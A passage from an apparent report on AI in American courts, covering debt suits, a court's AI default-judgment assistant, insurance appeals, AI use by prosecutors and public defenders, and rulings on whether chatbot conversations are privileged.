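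Lower costs can produce more suits by making smaller debts worth suing over. Suppose a company pays a $150 court fee and $100 for preparation, and eventually collects the full debt in 40% of its cases. Defendants answer 4% of the suits, and each answer costs the company $500 more, which averages $20 per suit. Each suit therefore costs $270, and the company breaks even on debts of $675. If software cuts preparation to $20, the break-even debt falls to $475, and people who owe between $475 and $675 become worth suing.

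If Engstrom's claim about costs is right, suits over small debts should have grown fastest. Researchers with case-level data could check this, since complaints usually state the amount, but the results wouldn't separate the effect of language models from that of older software.

### Why a chatbot does not reach most defendants

People who know they need to file an answer to a lawsuit can now draft one easily with a chatbot. R. Rex Parris, the mayor of Lancaster, California, used ChatGPT to draft an answer in a suit over a campaign to remove him from office. ChatGPT then offered to write requests for evidence and produced them within minutes. But Parris had been a trial lawyer for nearly 40 years and could judge the draft's quality.

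On 27 October 2025 a debt buyer sued Jamie Allard, an Alaska state representative, over $1,075. Allard first heard about the case from a reporter writing about debt suits. It was only days old, so the official papers may still have been on their way. Some defendants never get the papers, and a chatbot that has no information about a case can't alert them to it.

Defendants who receive the papers may still not respond. GBH News lists fear, work, child care and not recognising the name of the company that bought the debt among the reasons. A chatbot could explain what a debt buyer is and when the defendant's answer is due, but it wouldn't remove obstacles such as filing fees and child care. Default statistics don't separate defendants by their reasons for not responding, so they can't show how many more could take part in their cases with better software.

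AI may be more useful to people who discover a judgment later, perhaps when their wages are garnished. Law360 describes a self-represented litigant who persuaded a federal court in Connecticut to set aside a default judgment, even though the AI-generated filing contained fake citations. One ruling doesn't show how often this works, and by the time someone asks a court to reopen a case, the judgment may already have cost them money.

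When borrowers do fight, AI seems to make the case harder for the lender. Joseph Briggett, a lawyer who advises lenders, warns that borrowers without lawyers now file more sophisticated documents that can complicate and prolong a case (Briggett, in *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders*). He relies mainly on one federal case in Mississippi and has a professional reason to stress the risk, but other defence lawyers have said similar things about opponents who use AI.

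If more defendants answered, companies could change which suits they bring. In the example above, cheaper preparation lowered the break-even debt to $475. If 40% of defendants answered instead of 4%, answered cases would add an average of $200 to the cost of each suit instead of $20, and the break-even debt would rise to $925. That would more than undo the effect of the software, even if no defendant won. One defendant's answer has almost no effect on this calculation, though it may still get that person a better settlement or a dismissal.

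Simpler procedures may therefore help defendants more than better drafting. Pew recommends that states drop the written answer and its fee, and require GPS evidence that someone tried to deliver the court papers. These changes would help people who never use a chatbot, and would give those who do a better chance of benefiting from it.

### Checking the papers for an absent defendant

A court can also examine the company's evidence itself. Many states already require debt buyers to prove who owns the debt and the amount owed, but these rules do little if nobody enforces them. The Journalist's Resource describes a study of 88 suits by debt buyers in Connecticut from 2021 and 2022. None met all of the state's documentation requirements, yet the debt buyer won a default judgment in most of them.

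The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has been working with Stanford researchers on the AI assistant for default judgments described earlier. Before testing the assistant, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had already granted default judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late or missing essential evidence. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors the company should have corrected first.

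Many of the people in that last group probably did owe the money, so the share of flawed files is not the share of unjust judgments. The 4% is more serious because the court should have refused those judgments. It reviews up to 30,000 requests a year, so this rate would mean about 1,200 such judgments a year. The audit found only about eight of these cases, so the true number could plausibly be from about 600 to 2,500.

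The assistant converts the scanned files to text and finds the pages relevant to each legal requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out the quotations and tables that bear on that requirement. Ordinary software searches for each of these in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation using the evidence that remains. This check makes an invented quotation much less likely, though the model can still misread a genuine one.

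Pew reports that review with AI support can cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. These figures are the best results for individual requirements, not averages. A May 2026 draft of *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) gave them as reductions of "up to" those amounts. A later version, based on slightly fewer cases, raised both maximums.

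The law students who tested the assistant averaged roughly 94% accuracy with it and 88% without it, or about six mistakes per hundred decisions instead of twelve. Pew's 53% is therefore close to the average reduction in errors, even though the study reported it as a maximum.

The gain was less clear for the defects that matter most to defendants. Eleven of the reviews involved a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. Students working alone rejected 73% of these and students with the assistant rejected 82%, a difference of one case. The gain was larger for claims that asked for too much money. Students correctly rejected 61% of these without the assistant and 94% with it, though only 18 reviews involved that problem.

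The assistant also helped companies with valid claims. Students working alone often rejected adequate paperwork, and they did so less often with the assistant. On the serious defects, for example, they correctly accepted 91% of sound cases with the assistant and 82% without it. Developers of a tool for defendants would have no reason to make it point out that the company's evidence was good enough, but a court needs to avoid rejecting valid claims as well as accepting defective ones.

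The court may be able to achieve some of the improvement without AI. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, it had refused none on any of the grounds the researchers audited, although six had major defects. The students caught most such defects even without the assistant. They had a written checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's lawyers have less time and no standard checklist. A trial inside the court should therefore compare the assistant with a good checklist as well as with current practice.

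Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also followed some of its wrong recommendations on questions that others answered correctly without it. Busy staff might trust it more after months of seeing it get things right. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court. Stanford University (2026) announced new funding in August to test ways to help people without lawyers defend themselves.

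Debt buyers will also adapt. Once they learn what the assistant checks, they can fix their paperwork before filing. This helps defendants if the company finds the real contract or drops a claim that is too old, but not if it only produces neater documents for a debt that someone has already paid.

### Denials by health insurers

When a health insurer refuses to pay, its decision stands unless the patient or doctor challenges it. The patient normally appeals to the insurer first and can often request an independent review afterwards. A chatbot should be more useful here than in a debt case, because the patient usually knows about the denial, and a letter with medical records may be enough to contest it.

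In a 2025 survey by the association of state insurance regulators, more than four in five responding health insurers said they used AI or machine learning in some part of their business. The figure includes uses such as fraud detection and customer service, so it doesn't show how many insurers use AI to deny coverage for treatment.

The evidence on automated denials is suggestive but limited. A U.S. Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. Other changes occurred over the same period, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to the software. In a continuing lawsuit, patients' families accuse the company of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut such care short, and say more than 90% of the denials patients appealed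 were reversed. The company says the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is correct, it isn't the algorithm's error rate, because patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

Few patients appeal when a health insurer denies a claim. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 19% of in-network claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered.

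| Year | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| 2023 | 6% | 12% | 82% |
| 2024 | 8% | 12% | 81% |

Chatbots had no obvious effect on these numbers. The share of denials that people appealed was already rising before ChatGPT, from about 7.5% in 2019, and it levelled off between 2023 and 2024. The success rate barely changed. There could still be a small effect that the totals don't show, since they don't record who used AI to write an appeal and they end before the newest tools came out.

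Getting more people to appeal would reverse more denials than improving the appeals they already make. At the 2024 rates, patients appeal about 12 of every 100 denials and win nine or ten of those appeals. If AI made all 12 succeed, patients would win two or three more. If it led another 12 patients to appeal and half of them won, they would win six more.

Several companies now sell or give away AI-written appeals. One of them, Claimable, has reported a success rate of about 80%, which is much higher than the marketplace figure but about the same as the rate for all Medicare Advantage appeals. Claimable handles a different mix of treatments and insurers, so neither comparison shows whether its letters succeed more often than those patients write themselves. It may mainly help customers who would otherwise have accepted the denial, but its success rate doesn't show how many of them there are.

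## Surveys and interviews with prosecutors and defenders

Someone who ignores a debt suit usually loses by default, but a criminal court doesn't convict people for failing to file an answer. Under *Gideon*, a defendant who faces prison and can't afford a lawyer gets one. The problem in criminal cases is more often that the lawyer has too little time to read the case material before the client must decide whether to plead guilty. Prosecutors and defenders have both begun to use AI to help with this reading. The evidence on the gap between them comes from interviews, surveys, news reports about individual offices, and the logs of a system through which Texas prosecutors share evidence.

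### Money and caseloads

Prosecutors and defenders had unequal resources long before either had language models. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's chief prosecutor until 2022, told Marketplace in *Why are public defenders chronically overworked?* (2026) that California counties spend 56 cents on defence for every dollar they spend on prosecution. This ratio is only a rough measure of the gap. It overstates the gap because prosecutors also handle cases against people who hire their own lawyers, but it also leaves out police budgets, which fund much of the prosecution's investigating.

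California leaves its counties to fund trial-level defence, so the quality of a person's defence depends on where they are arrested. San Benito County paid a private firm a flat fee to represent poor defendants. Boudin said a report on the county found that the firm's lawyers spent less than five minutes with each client, filed no motions and took no cases to trial.

Caseloads elsewhere can be just as high. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found defenders in Utah with as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each and some in Louisiana with 1,000 clients. A lawyer with 1,000 clients who works about 2,000 hours a year can give each client two hours, including time in court. One police officer's body camera records more than six hours of video in a month.

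Defenders can't easily reduce this load by turning people away. In May 2025 Manohar Raju, San Francisco's public defender, told staff to refuse some new clients. A court later held him in contempt and imposed a $26,000 fine, which he challenged before an appeals court in November 2026. New Mexico's chief public defender was also held in contempt after the office, short of lawyers, failed to appear in five cases. An office that must accept every client can only work faster or do less for each one, which is why AI appeals to some defenders.

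The US Justice Department's last full census of prosecutors' offices covered 2007, and the next is due in 2026, according to the *Executive Director's Report* of the Texas District and County Attorneys Association, a professional body for prosecutors. National comparisons of prosecutors and defenders therefore have to rely on old data or on figures from a few states.

### What police and prosecutors use AI for

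AI can affect a criminal case before a prosecutor sees it. According to *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (News From The States, 2026), police in several New Jersey towns, including Mount Holly and Eastampton, now use AI to draft incident reports, and Trenton has a growing network of AI-powered cameras that track pedestrians and drivers. The incident report is often the first account of an arrest that the prosecutor and the defence receive.

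A reader of such a report may not know which parts came from the officer. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, e-mailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use in written narratives. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that a court commissioner had complained of having too little information about AI's role in two cases, one of them a domestic violence arrest. If the court couldn't tell what the software had contributed, the defence probably couldn't either. A defender who bought the same software would still have this gap in system access.

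Prosecutors use AI mainly to review evidence. The district attorney's office in Salt Lake County, Utah, uses it to review video, produce transcripts and do legal research, but not to write motions, according to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*. Sim Gill, the district attorney, said that humans remain in control. Some other offices report drafting charging documents with AI, according to Pulvino and colleagues. Their experiment found that an older model leaned towards prosecution.

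*Parity in Practice* (Clark, 2026), a white paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), gives a longer list of prosecutors' uses of AI, taken from the Vanderbilt Project on Prosecution Policy. Prosecutors use AI to extract and analyse data from phones, transcribe and translate recordings, black out private details in documents, and find patterns across cases. The list also includes probabilistic genotyping, which estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. Some of this software is much older than ChatGPT and does a single specialised job, so an office can count as using AI by this definition without having a language model.

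Some prosecutors consider themselves badly equipped too. In the National Law Review, a West Texas prosecutor argued that there is "a real AI gap in the criminal justice system" and that prosecutors need better and faster tools to detect fake evidence. Texas law gives the defence broad access to the prosecution's files but gives prosecutors little access to the defence's. The prosecutor warned that a defendant could present an AI-made recording at trial that prosecutors have had no chance to check. A small rural prosecutor's office may well have worse software than a large city's public defender, even if prosecutors have more money overall.

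### What defender offices use

Many defender offices also have AI, mainly for video. Clark reports that Kentucky's public defenders use the program JusticeText to search body-camera footage and say it saves them hours per case. Colorado's state defenders have used a similar product, Reduct, to mark important clips and prepare exhibits. A Wisconsin defender used JusticeText to find evidence of police misconduct, including detectives' deliberate destruction of evidence. Finding the same material manually would have taken a lot of searching.

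The Los Angeles County public defender began working with Amazon Web Services in 2023 on a system that reads scanned court papers and fills in case records. The system was meant to cut manual data entry by up to 85%, a target rather than a measured result. The California Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people, has used CoCounsel to look for inconsistencies in witness statements. NACDL wants defenders to adopt AI, so Clark had good reason to pick success stories. These examples show what the tools can do in a willing office, but not how often the tools fail or how many offices have nothing comparable.

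New Jersey's state public defender has gone further than most in using AI. Its staff can draft routine letters, memos and policies with a state-run tool that offers several language models, though they don't use it for legal briefs. The office also got a six-to-nine-month trial of CoCounsel at no extra cost. *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a search engine that the office built with Princeton researchers for its own files. A lawyer types in a legal question, and the software returns the most relevant of thousands of appeal briefs and other internal documents. The files stay on state computers, and lawyers read work by colleagues they already trust rather than text generated by a model.

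That search engine gives defenders a usable record of past cases, which Galanter thought only repeat players had. A public defender's office can build such a collection because it handles thousands of cases, even though most of its clients appear only once. A private lawyer who takes occasional court appointments has too few cases to do the same.

In some places, the two sides seem to be adopting AI together. The district attorney and public defender of Ventura County, California, both use it and see advantages and drawbacks, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026). Maryland's public defender keeps its case files in a system from Journal Technologies, which also sells versions for prosecutors and courts. Clark suggests that equal access might be easier where all three buy from the same company, but also notes that the largest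 vendors often design products for prosecutors first and sell them to defenders later. Some defenders distrust these products and worry that using one would make it harder to challenge the prosecution's use of the same system.

### How many lawyers use AI

Examples from individual offices don't show how common AI is on each side, and surveys show this only partly. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of all Texas lawyers use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw's CoCounsel. Legal research was the most common task. These figures provide a baseline, though they include corporate lawyers and others who never appear in criminal court.

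Jenia Turner, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), the answers suggest that criminal lawyers use AI cautiously and selectively, for tasks where they think the risk is low or a person can catch the mistakes. The published summary describes both groups in the same terms and gives no separate rates of use, so it doesn't show whether there is a large gap between them. Lawyers also have a reason to describe themselves as careful, because careless use of AI can lead to professional discipline.

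Prosecutors' organisations have also wanted better numbers. In November 2025, TDCAA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) survey* (2025) asked Texas prosecutors to complete an anonymous questionnaire from an unnamed law professor, and said the association was also curious about the subject.

Poorly funded offices don't always adopt AI late. Clark reports that legal aid organisations, which are not well funded, have been adopting AI at almost twice the rate of the wider legal profession. An overloaded office has more to gain from a tool that saves time, and a free or cheap tool takes up little of its budget. The 56-cent ratio is therefore a poor basis for estimating how far defenders lag behind prosecutors in AI, and nobody has yet established the size of that gap nationally.

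### Why some defenders do not use it

Cheong and colleagues at Princeton University asked public defenders about the obstacles they faced in using AI. Between March 2025 and March 2026, they interviewed 17 people in 14 sessions. Sixteen were current or former public defenders, six of whom were also law professors, and one was an investigator. All 17 had tried AI, but ten (59%) had never used it for work.

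With so few participants, one different answer would have changed that percentage by about six points. The sample also wasn't random. The researchers contacted more than 150 lawyers individually, got few replies, and could not pay government employees for their time. The busiest defenders were probably the least likely to take part. The 41% who had used AI at work can't be directly compared with the 62% of Texas lawyers, because the two studies covered different places and recruited participants differently. The interviews are much better evidence of what obstacles defenders face than of how many face them.

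Cost was one obstacle, especially for private lawyers who take public defence cases. One participant in Washington State couldn't afford Westlaw, a standard legal database, and relied on the free one that comes with state bar membership. A salaried defender said the county had to vet and fund every new technology, which made purchases slow and uncertain.

Some offices also limited lawyers to approved products, while others had no formal policy and told lawyers to be careful. Court-appointed private lawyers had more freedom to experiment but less money to do so. Some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI. One participant considered this requirement unenforceable because nobody agrees whether the term covers a spell checker.

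Every participant worried about confidentiality and said they would not enter anything that identified a client into an AI system unless their office had approved it or it had passed a strict confidentiality check. Two participants described prosecutors who hand over sensitive material, such as bank records or warrants that name informants, only if the defence agrees not to put it into an AI system. The defence then can't even use software to transcribe a recording. Because the agreement binds the defence, the prosecutor may still be free to run the same files through AI. The restriction may protect an informant's life, but it also lets one party limit which tools its opponent can use, and a bigger defence budget would not remove it.

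Nine participants found AI results unhelpful or unreliable. One asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial and got a case involving a mistrial, but the ruling concerned a later trial and a different issue. Another said that legal research products often cite real judgments for claims that aren't in them. These errors take longer to catch than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the judgment rather than spend a few seconds checking that it exists.

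This barrier is the most likely of the four to be out of date, because some of the interviews took place more than a year and a half ago and models have become much better at legal work since then. Better models do not remove the other three barriers, which are cost, the need for approval, and protective orders that prevent files from being shared with a model.

Sixteen of the 17 defenders were eager to use AI to make sense of the evidence they receive. They wanted transcripts, because they can read faster than listen, and summaries to help them decide which documents to read first. Eight wanted software to find particular moments, such as when an officer reads a suspect their rights. One described receiving twelve hours of video, of which ten probably had nothing to do with the crime. Another had a case with over 100,000 records, many of them duplicates.

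The researchers had expected legal research to be the main use for AI, but changed their questions when they learned that it is a small part of the job. This limits how far the experiments on law students, who mostly did legal analysis and drafting, apply to criminal defence. Few participants saw much use for AI in court or in planning a defence. Strategy often depends on the habits of a particular judge or prosecutor, and it's among the most confidential information a lawyer has. Some participants had also lost time talking clients out of advice from ChatGPT.

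### Evidence that lawyers never open

A defence lawyer can have a legal right to the evidence and a working copy of it but never look at it. A 2013 Texas law requires prosecutors to disclose nearly all relevant evidence, and many offices do so through a website that records which files the defence lawyer views or downloads. Braun, Wright and Turner obtained these records for 64,413 felony cases that four counties closed between 2018 and 2020 (*Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases*, 2025). They gave the counties invented names to keep the data confidential.

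| County | Felony cases | Lawyer opened no files | Lawyers with at least one such case | Usual pay for appointed lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 20,705 | 27% | 61% | Fixed fee |
| Rectangle | 25,755 | 4% | 36% | Hourly |
| Triangle | 15,236 | 19% | 61% | Fixed fee |
| Circle | 2,717 | 5% | 40% | Fixed fee, higher than in similar counties |

Across the four counties, defence lawyers opened none of the evidence files in roughly 9,700 cases, or about 15% of the total. In nearly all of these, the website was the only way to see the evidence. The share of lawyers with at least one unopened case makes the problem look worse than it is, because a lawyer with fifty cases is counted after neglecting only one. The share of cases probably understates the problem, because a lawyer who opened one file out of 300 counts as having used the evidence, and downloading a file doesn't prove that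 anyone read it.

Lawyers were more likely to open the files in serious cases. In every county, they opened no files in at most 4% of homicide cases, but they opened none in 32% of drug cases in Pentagon and 24% in Triangle. The most experienced lawyers were no more diligent than beginners, and in some counties they were less diligent, perhaps because they found the website harder to use or trusted themselves to judge a case without the files.

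How counties pay lawyers may matter too. Rectangle, which pays appointed lawyers by the hour, had the fewest unopened cases. Its appointed lawyers left 3% of their cases unopened, compared with 6% for lawyers hired by clients. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for watching another hour of video. But four counties are too few to isolate the effect of pay. Circle, a small county where other lawyers would soon notice neglect, did almost as well with fixed fees. Only Pentagon employed public defenders, who left 19% of their cases unopened, compared with 28% for appointed private lawyers there.

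Video was the hardest kind of evidence for lawyers to keep up with. In Triangle, the average number of video files per case rose from 0.9 in 2018 to 8.7 in 2020, and the share of cases with any video rose from 14% to 68%. Braun and colleagues estimated how likely a lawyer was to open a file in a baseline case, a 2018 robbery with an appointed lawyer and one file. The lawyer had about an 85% chance of opening the file if it was an image (odds of 5.77) and about a 19% chance if it was a video (odds of 0.24). Lawyers were also less likely to open any given file when a case had many files.

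These records predate ChatGPT, so they show a need that AI might meet rather than any effect of AI. Software that turns eight videos into searchable transcripts would address the problem that seems to have deterred lawyers most, but not all of the reasons they gave in interviews. For *Neglected Discovery*, Turner (2024) interviewed more than three dozen Texas defence lawyers, who mentioned the volume of files and poor technical skills, but also low pay, heavy caseloads, clients who wanted a quick result, and lack of diligence. Even if a tool cut six hours of review to one, a lawyer on a fixed fee would still get no extra pay for that hour.

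A file may go unopened because the client chose not to wait, rather than because the lawyer failed. A person in jail on a minor felony charge may get a plea offer that would let them go home at once, and may tell the lawyer to accept it before reviewing the evidence. Faster review could help this client most, because the lawyer might have time to spend an hour on a good summary before the offer expires, but not a week watching video.

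Braun and colleagues did not test whether lawyers who read the evidence get better results. They cite a 2017 study by Grunwald, which found that laws giving defendants more access to evidence had not improved charges, plea bargains or sentences in Texas and North Carolina. One possible explanation is that lawyers did not read the files. Another is that most of the evidence confirms the prosecution's case, so reading it faster would change few results. None of these studies, including the surveys and interviews about AI, measures whether AI or unread evidence changes verdicts or sentences.

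### Whether defenders have a duty to use AI

In *Parity in Practice*, which NACDL published in July 2026, Clark argues that defenders have an ethical obligation to use AI and that those who don't may represent their clients incompetently. Clark reasons that the adversarial system needs two capable sides, and that if prosecutors can search thousands of text messages from a phone in hours while the defence takes weeks, the defence may miss something important. American professional rules also require lawyers to be competent and diligent, and under an official comment on the competence rule, they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

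The rules support a weaker duty better than this strong one, because a lawyer who keeps up with a technology's benefits and risks could decide against using it. When applying the rules in detail, Clark describes a duty to understand what tools exist, how prosecutors use them, when to object to them and whether something similar would help a client. Clark also recommends choosing tasks that suit AI rather than using it as much as possible. A defender who studied the available products and rejected them all for a particular case could still meet this weaker duty.

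The strong version also puts the obligation on people who may not control the money. A county decides whether its public defender can buy a secure system, but the individual lawyer faces discipline for incompetence. Clark admits that the ethical framework "may demand what defenders cannot deliver" and calls for public funding and shared resources. The white paper suggests that a lawyer who lacks the necessary AI skills could decline the case, learn them or bring in a colleague who has them. Raju's fine shows that declining cases is of little use to a public defender, and a lawyer with hundreds of clients will struggle to learn the skills.

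When announcing the white paper, NACDL (2026) said that no single defender can match the government's investigators, data and time. Its executive director, Lisa Wayne, called AI one of the few tools that can help level the field. In the contest model, however, AI that multiplies both sides' effort equally would keep defenders from falling further behind but wouldn't make up for their smaller budgets. Evidence review might be an exception, because a defender who watches none of the video has more to gain from a transcript than a prosecutor whose staff already know what's on it.

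Many defenders who resist AI have reasons other than ignorance of it. Among Texas lawyers who chose not to use AI, 59% cited ethical concerns, the most common answer. In the Princeton interviews, some participants feared that new lawyers would never learn to think quickly in court or talk to frightened clients if software did too much of their preparation. One said that clients have "a right to counsel, not to machines". Time with a client can also affect the sentence, because clients may tell a lawyer things they are unlikely to volunteer to a chatbot. A participant described learning that a client had grown up with a violent father, which could allow a judge to choose a sentencing range of three to five years instead of five to ten.

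Inexperienced lawyers may also fail to notice bad advice. Clark gives the example of a junior defender who asks AI for questions to put to potential jurors. Defence lawyers normally use these questions to find people they want to remove. Unless the defender specifies this, the AI will probably suggest questions that reveal the most sympathetic jurors, and the prosecutor can then remove them.

Stammbach and Henderson think refusing AI outright is too simple, because most of the risks defenders mention come from software that generates text. A program that finds an old brief or the right minute of a video can't invent a judgment, and a lawyer can check its result immediately. Stammbach and Henderson built New Jersey's search engine, so they have an interest in the argument, but the distinction between searching and generating text is sound. It addresses the worry about made-up law better than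 the worry about confidentiality. New Jersey could keep its files on state computers, while a lawyer working alone would usually have to send files to a company. Courts are still working out what happens to confidential material after that.

### How either side's errors can harm the accused

Prosecutors must give the defence evidence that helps the accused, a duty American lawyers call *Brady* after the 1963 Supreme Court case that established it. If a prosecutor relies on AI to look for such evidence and the software misses it, the defence may never learn it exists. Turner points out that this can violate the defendant's constitutional rights and lead to a wrongful conviction. This can happen even if the prosecutor did not intend to hide anything.

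*AI Suppression* (Hartline, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) examines prosecutors' use of technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' labels how to sort documents. It found that the method can hide or reveal evidence that helps the accused, and that courts and government agencies give prosecutors almost no guidance on using it. If a prosecutor labels as relevant only the documents that support the charges, the software may rank evidence of an alibi near the bottom, where nobody looks. A prosecutor could instead train it to search for evidence that helps the accused, but has less reason than a defender to think of doing so.

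False statements of law can keep a defendant in jail. Clark describes an 11-page brief in which a California district attorney's office asked a court to hold a defendant without bail. According to *The New York Times*, the brief misrepresented the law, contained quotations that didn't appear in the judgments it cited, and had the hallmarks of AI writing. An overworked defender might not have had time to check every quotation and catch these errors.

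Errors by the defence also harm the defendant. A lawyer who trusts an incomplete AI summary may overlook a contradiction in a police officer's account and advise the client to plead guilty. Turner notes that this could amount to ineffective assistance of counsel, a ground for challenging a conviction, but the client may already be in prison by the time a court agrees. An Illinois Supreme Court justice confronted a defence lawyer over false descriptions of judgments in a brief. The lawyer, who had earlier admitted using the chatbot Grok to learn about one of the main issues, blamed an associate and reliance on a legal database.

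AI can also weaken a plea for mercy. When several relatives use a chatbot to write letters about a defendant's character, the letters may share the same phrases and lack the personal stories that persuade judges. A judge who suspects that a chatbot wrote some of the letters may discount all of them, including the sincere ones.

Giving both sides the same software protects the accused less than it seems to. Suppose a program misses one in ten video clips that would help the defense. If the prosecutor and defender use different programs whose mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one such clip in a hundred. If they use the same program in the same way, both may miss one in ten. A defender using the prosecutor's software could reduce this risk by searching with different instructions or watching some of the footage the program ranked as unimportant.

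## Court rulings on private AI use and on examining an opponent's AI

Before 2026, American judges had rarely addressed whether an opponent may read what a person types into a chatbot. The question matters most to people who prepare a case with no other help, because their chats may record their doubts, the weak points in their case and the arguments they plan to make. If the other side can get the chats, using AI may do these people more harm than good. Judges have dealt for longer with requests to examine an opponent's software, many of them from defendants whom the software had linked to a crime.

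### Whether an opponent can read a person's chats

Two American rules keep a party's preparations private. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared because of a lawsuit, such as notes on a witness. A client who tells an outsider what the lawyer said generally loses the privilege, but work product usually stays protected unless it reaches the opponent or is likely to.

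Neither rule protected Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on possible defences, then shared them with his lawyers, who had not suggested using Claude. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them.

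Privilege failed mainly because Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed, trained Claude on it and might disclose it to others, including government regulators. He thought it was perhaps "a closer call" whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, and noted that when prosecutors asked Claude, it replied that it couldn't give formal legal advice. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. Anything the lawyers had told him in confidence also lost its protection once he typed it into Claude.

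Rakoff rejected the work product claim because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner wrote them. He reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. He added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent for privilege purposes.

Heppner also cited a rule of criminal procedure under which the defence does not have to hand over documents the defendant made. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because agents had seized the documents under a search warrant. A defendant has no equivalent power to search a prosecutor's office for drafts.

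Rakoff announced the decision in court on 10 February 2026. On the same day, Anthony Patti (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment suit after her lawyers withdrew. The defendants demanded everything concerning her use of AI in the lawsuit, and Patti refused their demand.

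Patti relied on the federal rule for civil cases, which protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", whether or not a lawyer was involved. Warner had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs "are tools, not persons" and typing into one does not give the material to an opponent. Patti also thought the chats had little or no relevance, and told the defendants that their preoccupation with Warner's use of AI "needs to abate". The defendants would have lost this point even if Patti had taken Rakoff's view, because they filed the request after the deadline.

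In the same order, Patti let the company withhold two reports of internal investigations. Both sides kept their preparations private, but the company's included accounts of witness interviews, while Warner's were her own drafts. Warner had the witnesses' names, though, and could have questioned them herself.

In March, Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a discrimination suit against the company V2X, won similar protection. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) disagreed that a privacy policy ends all confidentiality. Nearly all electronic communication passes through a company's computers, and courts have not treated e-mail users as giving up their privacy for that reason. Chatbots also encourage users to confide in them. Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, which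 someone who is both party and advocate cannot do.

Two state courts followed in June. A Texas business court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company that had lawyers (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, 2026). The judge first read the conversations in private and ordered the company to hand over the pages that were not real preparation for the case (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). In a New York commercial dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, rather than the self-represented defendant, for every prompt, upload and answer behind his filings. Justice Rhonda Fischer cancelled the subpoena in *Assini v Hayward* (2026).

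A party can't withhold all of its AI chats by saying that they concerned a lawsuit. In October 2026 a federal court in Florida rejected a defendant's attempt to withhold all of his exchanges with AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). He could still claim protection for particular documents if he supplied evidence that he had prepared them for the litigation. Law firms do this work routinely, but a person with months of chats, only some of them about the case, may find it hard to do properly.

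The judges in these cases seem to disagree about whose thinking the work product doctrine protects, and not only about the facts. Rakoff expressly rejected an earlier civil ruling from his own district that had protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. Lee and colleagues see little conflict among the rulings, because Heppner was a criminal defendant who acted without telling his lawyers, but the Texas company had lawyers too. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), found Rakoff's work product ruling surprising. Other courts are free to reject all of these decisions, which come from trial courts.

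The published rulings are also a poor guide to what usually happens. Each came from a dispute in which one side knew or suspected that the other had used AI and asked for the record, and the other side objected. A self-represented person who receives a formal demand for their chats may just comply, and no judge would write an opinion about it. The rulings show that such a person has a good argument against handing over the chats in many civil courts, but they don't show how many people know to make it.

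Criminal defendants are worse off under the present rulings. Someone with an appointed lawyer who asks a free chatbot about the charges is in much the same position as Heppner. A poor suspect may have asked before getting a lawyer, since courts generally appoint one only after charges. It is hard to say how much this exposure affects verdicts. A jury later convicted Heppner of fraud, but that doesn't show the Claude documents contributed. At the February hearing, Rakoff suggested that the documents could cause problems if prosecutors used them at trial, according to EDRM's *A.I. Documents Deemed Not Privileged*.

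### Confidential files and business accounts

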